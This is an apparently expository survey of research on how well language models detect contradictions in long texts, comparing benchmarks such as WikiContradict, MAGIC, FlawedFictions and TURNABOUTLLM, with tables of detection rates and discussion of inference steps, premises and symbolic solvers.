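The same researchers used ConStory-Checker to compare stories written by different models. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 had the fewest reported errors, 0.113 per 10,000 words, including 0.061 in factual detail and 0.024 in timeline and plot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520 in total. GPT-4o had 0.711, with more than twice as many timeline errors as factual ones, though its stories averaged only 1,241 words.

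These are counts of reports, not of errors. Some reports are false alarms, and the program misses many real errors. If it makes R reports with precision P, then R × P of them are correct. If its recall is r, those correct reports are a fraction r of all the real errors, so

real errors ≈ R × P / r.

For timeline errors, P / r = 0.816 / 0.600 = 1.36, so 100 reported errors would suggest about 136 real ones. The next table shows the correction applied to two models, with all counts per 10,000 words.

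| Category | Factor | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported | Corrected | Qwen3-32B, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual detail | 1.35 | 0.224 | 0.303 | 0.120 | 0.162 |
| Timeline and plot | 1.36 | 0.128 | 0.174 | 0.191 | 0.260 |
| World and setting | 1.60 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Characters | 1.59 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Narrative and style | 2.63 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.179 |

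The correction multiplies every model's count within a category by the same factor, so it doesn't change which model looks best in that category, but it can change which kind of error looks most common. For example, Qwen3-32B's reports include nearly twice as many factual errors as narrative ones, but after the correction, narrative errors slightly outnumber factual ones.

The correction assumes that precision and recall are the same in ordinary stories as in the test. Precision is especially doubtful, because the test stories contained far more errors. ConStory-Checker raised 72 false alarms in the 200 test stories, or 0.36 per story, but in GPT-5's stories it made only 0.09 reports per story, correct or not. Its false alarm rate must therefore have been lower there, and nobody measured how many of those reports were correct. Some of the 72 may also have been real mistakes that Qwen3-235B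 made by accident. If only half of the timeline reports in ordinary stories were correct, the correction factor would be 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83, and there would be fewer real errors than reports.

Recall depends on the mix of errors within a category. Suppose that ConStory-Checker finds 90% of direct mismatches in dates and 30% of derived conflicts. Its recall is 60% if the two are equally common. If derived conflicts are three times as common as direct mismatches, its recall falls to 45% and the correction factor should be 1.81 instead of 1.36. A correction based on a test with an equal mix would then understate the number of errors, and most of the errors the checker missed would be derived conflicts.

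*CliniCIRCA* (2026) gives a real example of a nearly correct total that hides many missed errors. Human reviewers found 608 errors in the dates and times that a system had assigned to events in 52 clinical notes on mental health patients. A language model acting as judge reported 602, but the reviewers had not marked 200 of those. If the other 402 match the reviewers' errors, the judge's precision and recall were both about two thirds, and the correction factor is close to 1. The judge's misses were heavily concentrated in cases where the system had given an event a more specific time than it should have. The reviewers found 175 such errors involving patients' earlier medications and personal details, and the judge missed 169 of them.

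## Detection rates when a contradiction must be inferred

Researchers can sort contradictions by the number of inference steps needed to detect them, as well as by subject. An inference step is a calculation or deduction that produces a fact the text doesn't state. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a conflict implicit if it takes at least two steps, but *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) calls it implicit if it takes any reasoning, even a single subtraction.

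### A subtraction about the Lusitania

Wikipedia's editors tag passages that contradict each other. Hou and colleagues checked 261 of these tags, accepted 130 as valid and used those 130 to write 253 test items. Each item has a question and two passages that give different answers to it. Annotators labelled 161 of the conflicts explicit and 92 implicit.

In one explicit conflict, one passage says three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and the other says two. An implicit conflict concerns the sinking of the liner Lusitania. One passage gives 1,959 people on board and 1,195 deaths, which leaves 764 survivors, but the other gives a different number of survivors.

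The subtraction is valid only if everyone on board either survived or died and both passages count the same people in the same way. If a passenger was rescued but died a week later, one source could count that person as a survivor and another as a death. The totals would then differ slightly even though neither source had miscounted.

An implicit contradiction can depend on the meaning of a word rather than on conflicting constraints. In one pair of passages, one calls a group of organisms "monotypic" and the other uses the phrase "species to species", which implies more than one species. To see the contradiction, a reader needs to know what "monotypic" means but doesn't have to calculate anything.

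In the test closest to a checker's work, Hou and colleagues gave five models both passages and asked whether the passages contained conflicting information that could lead to different answers. People judged the replies. Hou and colleagues also removed the contradictions by hand and asked again. The last column shows how often each model correctly said that the repaired passages did not conflict.

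| Model | Explicit conflicts found | Implicit conflicts found | Repaired passages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.7% | 76.5% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.3% | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 89.7% | 52.9% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6.7% | 0% | 83.3% |

All five models found a smaller share of the implicit conflicts than of the explicit ones. The test was small, with 30 explicit cases and, judging by the percentages, 17 implicit ones. GPT-4 found 29 of the explicit conflicts and 13 of the implicit ones, so its true rate on implicit conflicts could be anywhere from about 53% to 90%. Llama-3 found 28 explicit and 8 implicit conflicts, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

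The better models also often reported conflicts that didn't exist. GPT-4 reported a conflict in 40% of the repaired explicit cases and 41% of the repaired implicit ones. Because these rates are so close, a general tendency to answer "yes" can't explain its lower score on implicit conflicts. Llama-2 accepted so few repaired passages that its 89.7% score is weak evidence of its ability to find contradictions.

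The models did much worse when they had to answer the question itself. Even when the prompt warned of contradictory information, GPT-4's answer properly reflected both passages in only 10.4% of cases. Llama-3's did so in 60.0% of explicit cases and 17.6% of implicit ones. On all 253 items, with Llama-3 as the judge, Llama-3 scored 55.9% on explicit conflicts and 28.3% on implicit ones, and six of the seven models tested did better on explicit conflicts.

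### Chains of two or three facts

WikiContradict's explicit and implicit cases involve different facts from different articles, so the implicit ones may be harder for reasons unrelated to inference. *MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) makes a somewhat more controlled comparison. It starts with facts from Wikidata, a database that records each fact as two things and a relation between them, such as "Tocantins contains Novo Jardim". OpenAI's o3-mini wrote contradictions of these facts, people removed the poor ones, and another model turned each set of facts into a pair of short texts.

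Some contradictions involve a single relation, such as when one text says that two territories overlap and another says that they do not. Others require the reader to combine two or three facts. For example, one text might say that the Brazilian state of Tocantins contains the town of Novo Jardim, while another says that Tocantins borders Mato Grosso and that Mato Grosso contains Novo Jardim. To infer this spatial contradiction, the reader must know that a town lies in only one state.

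The next table covers pairs of texts with exactly one contradiction, 208 with a single relation and 300 with a chain. "Noticed" means the model reported a conflict, and "located" means it also identified the right place in both texts.

| Model | Single relation, noticed | Single relation, located | Chain, noticed | Chain, located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 87% | 87% | 36% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 79% | 71% | 55% |
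| Llama-3.1-70B | 71% | 63% | 60% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% | 48% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 43% | 39% | 23% | 13% |
| Average | 71% | 63% | 46% | 33% |

Every model detected fewer of the chains. The direction of this difference is more certain than the individual scores. Each model had three attempts at each pair, and the definition of the score doesn't make clear whether one success was enough. Llama also gave no usable reply in nearly half of its runs on the full test.

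o1 had the largest fall, which is surprising because it was the only reasoning model of the five. It had the best score on single relations and the second worst on chains. Lee and colleagues found that it often answered "no conflict" in ambiguous cases, and their example suggests that some of those answers were right. In outline, one text says that A consists of B, while the other says that A has C and that B is not part of C. All three statements can be true, as when A is a car, B is its engine and C is one of its wheels. They conflict only if "consists of B" means that A contains nothing else.

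Results for texts with several contradictions also fit this explanation. If o1 had an independent 36% chance of noticing each chain, it would notice at least one of four about 83% of the time, but it reported a conflict in only 62% of pairs with four chains. Its misses seem to cluster in certain texts, as they would if it consistently rejected some kinds of chain as contradictions. Text length could also explain this pattern, since scores fell as the texts grew longer.

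In a pilot study, three trained annotators read 20 examples each and recognised an average of 92.5% of the planted contradictions. But every pair in the test contains a contradiction, so a model that always reported one would get a perfect score for noticing. GPT-4o-mini may lead o1 partly because it reports contradictions more readily.

Lee and colleagues also ran the same five models on 103 pairs of passages from WikiContradict. GPT-4o-mini detected 82.5% of the conflicts and o1 detected 74.8%. These later results cover real contradictions, but the models are now old.

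### Conflicts that need a third document

Many systems search a collection for relevant documents and pass them to a language model, which then writes an answer. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested whether models notice when such documents disagree. They made 1,867 sets of documents, 700 of them without a planted contradiction. The others contained one of three kinds:

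- In 356 sets, two documents contradict each other directly. One states that Apple Remote Desktop is a Macintosh application, and the other states that it is not.
- In 320 sets, two documents are compatible until a third is taken into account. For example, the Smiths always holiday in the tropics in winter, they ski every winter, and they take only one holiday a year.
- In 491 sets, a single document contradicts itself. One says that a basketball player entered his league's all-time top five scorers on a certain day, then says that he did not.

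The models received each whole set of documents and had to classify it as containing conflicting information or not. The table gives each model's results with the prompt, plain or step-by-step, that gave the higher recall. The rates for conflicts that need a third document are calculated from each model's overall recall and its rates for the other two kinds, and the false alarm rates from precision and recall.

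| Model | Two documents | Third document needed | Within one document | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 83% | 44% | 45% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 45% | 33% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 23% | 20% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 32% | 23% | 22% |

All four models found direct contradictions between two documents most often. They found conflicts that required three documents less often, as one would expect if inference made contradictions harder to find. Inference can't explain why they also found self-contradictions less often, because the published examples are mostly plain negations, sometimes with the denial in the next sentence. Three of the four models found self-contradictions even less often than the three-document conflicts.

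The wording of the question may explain part of this, since a model asked "Do the documents contain conflicting information?" could reasonably look only for disagreements between documents. The distance between the conflicting statements may also matter. With a plain prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet's detection rate for direct contradictions was 18.8 percentage points higher when the two documents were far apart in the set, though step-by-step reasoning almost removed this difference. In ContraDoc, GPT-4 also did worse when the two sides of a contradiction were close together.

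Some of the conflicts that need a third document also appear not to be contradictions. The Smiths, for example, might ski at a local slope on Saturdays, which isn't a holiday. In another published example, two documents describe an artist in identical printed text, so they cannot exclude each other whatever the third one adds. Two annotators who reviewed a sample recognised 84 of 100 contradictions of the other two kinds but only 17 of 40 of these. That is 43%, close to the best models' 44% and 45%. Gokul and colleagues take the annotators' misses as a sign that the contradictions are subtle. If some of them aren't contradictions, though, a model that answered "no" to those was right but was scored as a miss.

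### 306 turns from detective games

In the *Ace Attorney* games, the player is a lawyer who exposes false testimony by presenting evidence that contradicts it. *TURNABOUTLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) turns 306 such moments from this series and the similar game *Danganronpa* into a test. In each turn, a model reads descriptions of the characters, about 21 pieces of evidence and about six statements from a witness. It must name a statement and the piece of evidence that refutes it. A typical turn has well over a hundred possible pairs, so guessing would rarely succeed.

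DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored highest of the twelve models, at 45.7%. The models knew that each turn contained a contradiction, so the test only required them to find its two sides and did not penalize false alarms. Some turns were easy to guess, since four models still averaged about 15% when Yuan and colleagues removed the descriptions and left only names, such as the name of a weapon.

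For each turn, people who knew the games wrote out the reasoning from the evidence and testimony to the contradiction, step by step. These chains average 3.6 steps, and the longest has ten. Average accuracy within each model family fell as the number of steps increased. Accuracy did not fall as the number of possible pairs grew, which suggests that the number of steps added more difficulty than the number of pairs to search.

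The annotators used their judgment to count these steps. They chose how finely to divide each argument and assumed ordinary circumstances at each step. A chain of eight steps therefore has more places where a model can make a mistake, but also more premises that are open to doubt. Either could explain the decline in accuracy.

Models were generally best at detecting numerical contradictions and worst at detecting temporal or causal ones. The published examples suggest that this gap reflects differences in how much inference the contradictions require, rather than arithmetic being easy to check and dates being hard.

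| Type | Evidence | Testimony | What the reader has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The victim was struck a single blow | The accused hit her twice | Nothing beyond comparing one with two |
| Physical | The victim wore a plain shirt | He always wore a flowery shirt | Almost nothing |
| Spatial | The bullet entered the chest | The shot came from behind | The chest is on the front of the body |
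| Temporal | The shots came just after midnight on 25 December | They came as she said "It's almost Christmas!" | Christmas Day begins at midnight |
| Causal | The weapon carries the defendant's fingerprints | The defendant never touched it | Fingerprints come from touching |

The numerical example is a direct mismatch, while the temporal and causal ones need a premise from outside the text. Yuan and colleagues describe the numerical cases as counting and comparison, so many of the other numerical cases are probably direct mismatches too. Some are harder, and the solution to one especially difficult turn combines numerical and spatial reasoning. A fair comparison between types would need numerical and temporal cases with the same number of steps, but Yuan and colleagues report accuracy by type and by number of steps only separately.

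All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and no results for newer ones seem to have been published.

### Long chains without contradictions

One simple explanation for these results is that a model can make an error at any step, so it is more likely to miss a contradiction that takes more steps to find. If a model completes each step correctly 90% of the time, it will complete three steps correctly 73% of the time and six steps 53% of the time.

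*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests that explanation with sixteen openly available models. In one part, a model received a fact and a series of rules of the form "if A, then B", and had to follow the rules to the end. Without irrelevant rules, most models were nearly always right on chains of up to 128 steps. A model that got 95% of 128-step chains right would make a mistake in about one step in 2,500, if its errors were independent. Yet contradiction detection was the clearest weakness in the study. Models trained to reason did better but were still far from reliable, and their success depended on where the contradiction appeared.

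These models could follow a chain of rules laid out for them, so accumulated small errors are unlikely to be the main reason they missed contradictions. In a rule chain, the last fact shows which rule to use next, but a model looking for a contradiction must first work out for itself which statements to combine.

Models make more errors on longer chains of inference when they can't write out their reasoning. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models, with reasoning switched off, on questions that require linking several facts. When the prompt supplied the facts, all three models answered at least 94% of the three-step questions correctly. At six steps, one model answered 29% correctly and the other two did no better than chance. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more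 steps, although they knew each fact individually.

This test measured question answering, but its result plausibly extends to checkers. Some inferred contradictions depend only on facts in the text, as with the survivors of the Lusitania. Others require facts from memory, as with the claim that Lincoln met Kennedy. A checker that answers immediately will probably most often miss contradictions that depend on several unstated premises.

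OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model that can work through such chains before answering, flagged nearly all of the contradictory spatial relationships that Lin and colleagues gave it. It did much better than o1 did on the chains from Wikidata, possibly because statements about positions on a map leave little room for disagreement about premises.

### Newer models on implied requirements

Results for 2026 models come from a related task, detecting conflicts between a user's own requests. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) asked models to label a user's latest message as compatible with earlier ones, an open change of mind, or an implicit conflict. In their example, a user wants a trip planned for his wife and children, then asks for a dinner with paired wines and a late-night jazz show.

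On a set of 100 conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 40% of the 60 implicit conflicts, and GPT-5.5 recognised 11.7%. Their recall on the other two labels averaged 85% and 82.5%. The models usually mistook an implicit conflict for an ordinary request. When sixteen models only had to reply to the user, they pointed out an average of 20% of the implicit conflicts.

The low scores may reflect a disagreement about what counts as a conflict. For example, the parents could hire a babysitter, and a person who asked for both things might be annoyed to hear that they clash. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 2,487 examples labelled using their definitions, and it then did better overall than Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model. Training on so few examples is unlikely to have improved the small model's reasoning in general. It probably learned what the annotators count as a conflict.

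### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared how often a checker finds the same contradiction when it is stated as a negation and when it must be inferred. The existing comparisons all vary something else too, such as the topic, the length of the text or the firmness of the premises.

The studies agree that models detect fewer contradictions when more inference is needed. All five models in WikiContradict's direct test found fewer implicit conflicts, all five in MAGIC found fewer conflicts that depended on a chain of facts, and all four in the study of retrieved documents found fewer conflicts that needed a third document. These studies use real Wikipedia errors, database facts and invented documents, so a flaw peculiar to one source can't explain the whole pattern, though a flaw they share could explain part of it. Conflicts that need more inference also tend to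 rest on more premises, and models may be marked wrong for not accepting a doubtful premise.

For the same reason, the comparisons can't show how much an inference step lowers recall. The gap between easier and harder conflicts was 20 percentage points for GPT-4 on WikiContradict. On MAGIC, it was 15 points for GPT-4o-mini and 51 for o1. None of these figures is a safe estimate for a current model checking a report.

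A direct test would be simple to build. Suppose a page-long document says that Marta turned six in 2010. Researchers could make four versions by adding a different sentence at the same place in each. The first says that she did not turn six that year, the second that she turned nine that year, and the third that she turned twenty in 2021. The fourth says that she turned seventeen in 2021, which is consistent, so any objection to it is a false alarm. A model would have no valid reason to reject the premise that people age one year per year. With about 100 documents of each kind, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 75%.

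## Where checkers lose a conflict and what helps

Suppose an investigator writes a 30-page report on a company's travel expenses. On page 3, Marta leaves Madrid by car at 9:00 on 3 May. On page 20, she opens a meeting in Barcelona at 11:00 the same day. To catch this derived conflict, a checker has to get through five steps:

1. Bring the two sentences together, out of several hundred.
2. Supply the background premise that the drive is about 620 km and that cars do not travel at 300 km/h.
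3. Calculate that she would have had to average 310 km/h.
4. Decide whether a charitable reading removes the conflict, for example that she opened the meeting by video link.
5. Report the conflict, even if the user only asked for a summary.

This list sorts the evidence and is not an established account of how models work. A model may take several steps at once, and when it misses a conflict, its output looks the same whichever step failed. The existing studies each test one or two of the steps, so explanations of which step failed in a particular case are mostly conjecture.

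### Bringing the statements together

Comparing every pair of sentences avoids the search but can produce many false alarms. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) measured this with plot holes in stories. To create a plot hole, a model listed facts from a story's first act and rewrote the story with one of them reversed. A program then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people judged each result, and a majority had to agree that the plot hole was real.

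This gave 207 short stories with a plot hole, and the researchers added 207 unaltered ones. The stories average 731 words. A second set has 97 flawed and 103 unaltered fairy tales, averaging 2,703 words.

In the table below, "yes or no" is the share of stories that a checker classified correctly. "Located" also requires the checker to correctly identify at least one sentence on each side of the plot hole. A checker that reports no plot hole in an unaltered story gets full credit on both measures.

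| Checker | Short, yes or no | Short, located | Long, yes or no | Long, located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended reasoning | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 38% | 53% | 16% |
| Sentence-pair classifier | 53% | 4% | 48% | 0% |
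| Always "no plot hole" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| English students | 76% | 68% | – | – |

The sentence-pair classifier's score of 4% means that it flagged more than nine in ten of the unaltered short stories as contradictory, since passing even a tenth of them would have given it a higher score. Two sentences can seem contradictory in isolation but be compatible within the story, such as when a character is poor at the beginning and rich at the end.

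Every model in the table did worse on the long stories, which have nearly four times as many words and so roughly 14 times as many pairs of sentences. The best result for location, 53%, was barely higher than the score for always answering "no plot hole".

The drop may reflect a failure to bring the right sentences together, but a longer story also contains more passages that a model can misread, and the long set consists entirely of fairy tales, while the short set is more varied. On ContraDoc, GPT-4 also had problems besides finding the right sentences.

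One remedy is to train a model to consider more sentences. Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy on ContraDoc rose from 38.5% to 51.1%, though it still got nearly half of its answers wrong. ConStory-Checker instead narrows the search by using a separate prompt for each category of error.

Removing irrelevant text may also help. Wang and colleagues, who studied conflicts between a user's own requests, varied how much of the chatbot's earlier replies they gave their trained checker. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was highest (81.0%) when they kept the beginning and end of each reply and cut the middle. It was 78.4% with the full replies and 78.5% with none.

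Cutting text can create a contradiction that the original doesn't have. In one fairy tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Ahuja and colleagues found that a summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the brothers, so the dragon appeared to chase the prince while asleep. A checker that read only this summary would report a conflict that isn't in the story. A summary could also hide a real conflict by dropping one side of it.

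A safer way to check Marta's journey might be to extract every statement that gives a person, a place and a time, then sort the list by person and date. This would put the sentences from pages 3 and 20 next to each other. This is conjecture, and the method would help only if the extraction were complete.

### Supplying the premise

The investigator has no reason to mention the distance from Madrid to Barcelona, so the checker has to supply it. Ahuja and colleagues include such outside knowledge in their definition of a plot hole. They count a statement as an error if the rest of the story and readers' beliefs about the world together imply that it is false. Readers with different beliefs can therefore disagree about whether a story has a plot hole.

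The best evidence that models miss conflicts at this step comes from Wang and colleagues. In their family trip example, the requests for wine and late-night jazz are a problem only if one assumes the trip should suit children. Annotators wrote down the reason for each conflict, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning of four models included it. The models usually labelled the message as ordinary when they left the reason out, and were more likely to recognise the conflict when they included it.

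This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, because a model that has already classified a message as ordinary has no need to explain why it might not be. The smallest of the four models, Qwen3.5-4B, also sometimes gave the right reason and then chose the wrong label.

Training raised that model's recall of implicit conflicts from 12.6% to 84.1% on the full test of 300 conversations. Its F1 across all three labels rose from 46% to 81%, so it hadn't simply learned to call every message a conflict. The training examples listed the requirements behind each conversation, including unstated ones such as "suitable for children". A model checked that the old and new requirements clashed, then checked the finished conversation. When the researchers replaced this with a single check of the finished conversation, recall after training was only 24.4%.

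An extra reward for naming the right pair of requirements made little difference. Recall was 83.3% without it and 84.1% with it, a gap that could be due to chance. The test concerned users' wishes, so its results may not apply to distances or dates.

Making a checker write down the unstated facts before it gives a verdict could plausibly help, but this is mostly conjecture for constraint conflicts. In Zhang and Lu's image test, a model corrected all 50 of its wrong counts once the prompt stated the starting number, which suggests that writing a fact down can make a model use it. But the Llama model that Lin and colleagues trained on the coordinates of US states remained inconsistent about where the states were, so a checker may need a fact written out even if it learned that fact in training.

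### Calculating with a solver

Current models can easily divide 620 by 2. Longer calculations are harder, but in 2025 reasoning models already did far better than other models on chains of distances. A checker can also hand the calculation to a solver, a program that tests whether a set of constraints has any solution.

*SymboUQ* describes a solver of this kind for spatial reasoning. The solver takes a description of a scene as given, translates each claim a model makes about it into constraints, and tests the claims in order. In the paper's example, A is above B, B is right of C, and D is near E. A model has to give A's position relative to C, and it makes six claims.

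| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. B is right of C | Entailed | The description includes this |
| 2. A is upper right of C | Entailed | It follows from the positions of A, B and C |
| 3. D is near C | Unknown | The description doesn't settle it |
| 4. The arrangement is now clear | Unknown | It contains no relation to translate |
| 5. A is upper left of C | Contradicted | A must be to the right of C |
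| 6. Conclusion: A is upper left of C | Not evaluable | Claim 5 has already made the set impossible |

The program treats horizontal and vertical positions separately. It translates "A is above B" as "A is at least one unit higher than B and has the same horizontal position". It translates "B is right of C" as "B is at least one unit farther right than C and at the same height". Let a, b and c be the horizontal positions, with larger numbers farther right. Claim 5 then leads to three constraints that cannot all be true:

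- c − b ≤ −1, because B is right of C.
- b − a ≤ 0, because A is directly above B.
- a − c ≤ −1, because claim 5 puts A to the left of C.

Adding the constraints gives 0 ≤ −2, so they form a negative cycle, like the one in the biographer's dates.

The program recognises nine relations: the eight directions and "same position". A claimed direction is entailed if each of the other eight relations produces a conflict, because the claimed one must then be true. A claim is unknown if the constraints neither require it nor rule it out. Claim 3 is unknown because the program does not chain "near".

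Claim 6 repeats claim 5 but gets a different verdict. Once the program adds claim 5 to the set, no arrangement fits, so any later claim would also fail. If the program called each one contradicted, it would count one mistake several times.

For each contradicted claim, the program also calculates a repair cost, which is the smallest number of the model's earlier claims it would have to remove to make the new claim fit. It never removes part of the original description. It tries removing up to three claims and records 4 if that isn't enough. Claim 5 contradicts the description itself, so removing earlier claims doesn't help and its repair cost is 4.

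The result depends on how "above" is translated. If it only meant "higher than", the description would allow A to be to the upper left of C. Claim 5 would still contradict claim 2, but only claim 2 would need to be removed to make the claims consistent. The size of the repair does not show which claim is false.

### How well the solver did

The researchers first tested the program on 19,234 pairs of simple claims. In each pair, one claim repeated a relation from the description and the other changed it to an incompatible one. The program classified every claim correctly. But each false claim directly contradicted a sentence about the same two objects, so the result shows that the program can translate simple sentences reliably but is little evidence of how well it detects derived conflicts.

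The program did less well on reasoning that four small language models wrote for five collections of spatial questions. It could translate 61% to 78% of the claims in that reasoning, depending on the collection. Its "entailed" verdicts were right 81% to 87% of the time, and its "contradicted" verdicts 64% to 74% of the time. The researchers don't report recall for contradictions, so we don't know what share of the real contradictions the program caught.

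The main purpose of *SymboUQ* is to predict whether a model's final answer is correct. The researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 50%. With answers from Mistral-7B, a fixed rule based on the solver's verdicts scored 77% on one collection and 68% on another, but between 45% and 50% on the other three.

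The full system also uses the language model's internal activations and the probabilities it assigned to its words. It scored 66% to 84% on the same five collections. Across all four models, its AUROC was about 8% higher in relative terms than the best alternative's. It needs about 128 questions with known answers from each new collection to be useful.

### What a solver cannot fix

A solver gives an exact answer to the problem it receives, but that problem may differ from the one in the text. On StepGame, one of the five collections, about a third of the "contradicted" verdicts were wrong. The program probably caused most of these errors by misreading sentences. Some of the claims may have fit the description and clashed only with an earlier unsupported claim by the model, but this can't explain most of the errors, because only 9% of the contradictions there depended on an unsupported claim.

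Translation errors are more likely to affect a conflict that involves more sentences. If a program translates each sentence correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will translate both sentences about Marta correctly 64% of the time and all three of the biographer's statements correctly 51% of the time. The system that Zhyrko and colleagues built for tribunal deadlines had a similar weakness, because it often couldn't find the starting date.

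Vague quantities are a different problem, because even a perfect reader can't turn them into exact numbers. Suppose the investigator writes that Marta left "around nine" and that the meeting began "in the late morning". A program might read these as 8:30 to 9:30 and 11:00 to 12:00. That gives her at most three and a half hours, so she would have to average at least 177 km/h, which is still implausible. If she left "in the morning" and the meeting began "by noon", she could have set off at 6:00 and averaged 103 km/h. The verdict therefore depends on how wide an interval someone chose for each phrase.

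A solver also can't detect a missing premise. If it lacks the distance or a limit on the car's speed, it will find that both sentences can be true. If a premise is wrong, it can report a false conflict with nothing to mark it as doubtful, so a checker should print the premises with each conflict.

### Deciding whether a charitable reading works

Models make mistakes in judging whether sentences create a contradiction even when the relevant sentences are marked for them. GPT-4o screened the altered stories in FlawedFictions before people judged them. It received each story with the changed sentences marked and had to say whether they created a contradiction. Annotators saw only the stories that it confirmed in at least four of five attempts, and they rejected about 30% of those. Some of the rejected stories may have contained real plot holes that the annotators overlooked, but many probably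 contained changes that a reader could reconcile with the rest of the story.

Ahuja and colleagues also looked at the errors that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made on the finished test. The models treated a bluffing character as inconsistent and magic in fairy tales as a break in logic. In one story, a character promises not to try any suit more than once and then tries several suits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction, although trying several suits once each keeps the promise.

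Models also raised false alarms when they lost track of quantities or time, for example by miscounting the characters still alive. Calculation errors can therefore lead a model to report a false conflict as well as miss a real one. People rarely made such mistakes. They had higher precision than the best models but lower recall, mainly because they overlooked details.

More reasoning did not reliably help. On the short stories, o1's score for locating plot holes was 65% at low effort and 64% at high effort. On the long stories, the score for OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 46% at low effort to 42% at medium and 7% at high. To score that low, it must have reported a plot hole in at least 88 of the 103 unaltered stories. Ahuja and colleagues often saw reasoning models settle on a mistaken idea of a plot hole and keep pursuing it.

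Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception. Extended reasoning raised its location score from 55% to 66% on the short stories and from 29% to 37% on the long ones. Reasoning models also did much better than other models on impossible layouts. One possible explanation is that longer reasoning helps when the premises are clear and the calculation is hard, but gives a model more chances to infer a conflict that isn't there when the text allows several readings. Nobody has tested this directly, and all of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

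Ahuja and colleagues had a second copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether each plot hole reported by the first was legitimate. On the long stories, this raised the location score from 35% to 50%, probably by removing false alarms, but 50% is no better than always answering "no plot hole". On the short stories, the score rose only from 67% to 68%, and accuracy on whether a story had a plot hole at all fell from 76% to 74%.

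Even with the second opinion, the checker reported plot holes in 14% of the unaltered short stories and in 31% of 200 other human-written fairy tales. Some of these stories may contain real plot holes, since nobody had confirmed that they were free of errors.

A checker can also miss a conflict by interpreting the text too generously. Before its training, Qwen3.5-4B recognized that wine and late-night jazz might not suit children, but because the user had written "also add", it treated the request as a natural extension of the trip and labelled it ordinary. As with the 200 staff, the most useful report in such a case may be conditional. "Marta cannot have driven to Barcelona in time, unless she joined the meeting remotely" would help an editor more than a plain yes or no.

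### Reporting a conflict nobody asked about

People often use language models to summarise a text or answer questions about it, not to check it. In the first part of their study, Wang and colleagues gave sixteen models 60 conversations that ended in an implicit conflict and let the models reply normally. Another model judged whether each reply recognised the conflict. Eight models recognised at most 20% of the conflicts, and the best two each recognised 31.7%. The researchers then asked the same models to label the user's last message.

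| Model | Recognised in a normal reply | Labelled as a conflict when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Average of all sixteen | 19.8% | 25.0% |

Eleven models did better when asked and five did worse. GPT-5.5 unexpectedly did worse, with one of the largest changes of any model. It may have mentioned concerns in its replies that fell below its threshold for labeling a conflict, though this is a guess. The two columns also use different standards, because a reply counted if it acknowledged the problem in any form, while a label had to match the annotators' label.

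An explicit question helped only a little on average with these soft conflicts. It probably helps more when the conflict is clear, as Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases suggest. Anyone looking for contradictions should therefore ask about them in a separate request before asking for a summary or an answer. Wang and colleagues recommend having a separate model check each message for contradictions before the chatbot replies.

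### Conflicts that show up only in a model's activations

Yang and colleagues looked for internal traces of conflicts that a model's output doesn't mention. They used ContextConflict, a dataset in which several passages of evidence disagree, and scored seven models on questions about three types of conflict. In the inferential type, different lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions. In the misinformation type, some passages are false. In the temporal type, the passages are true at different times. For some of these models, the table gives the share of questions they answered correctly.

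| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |

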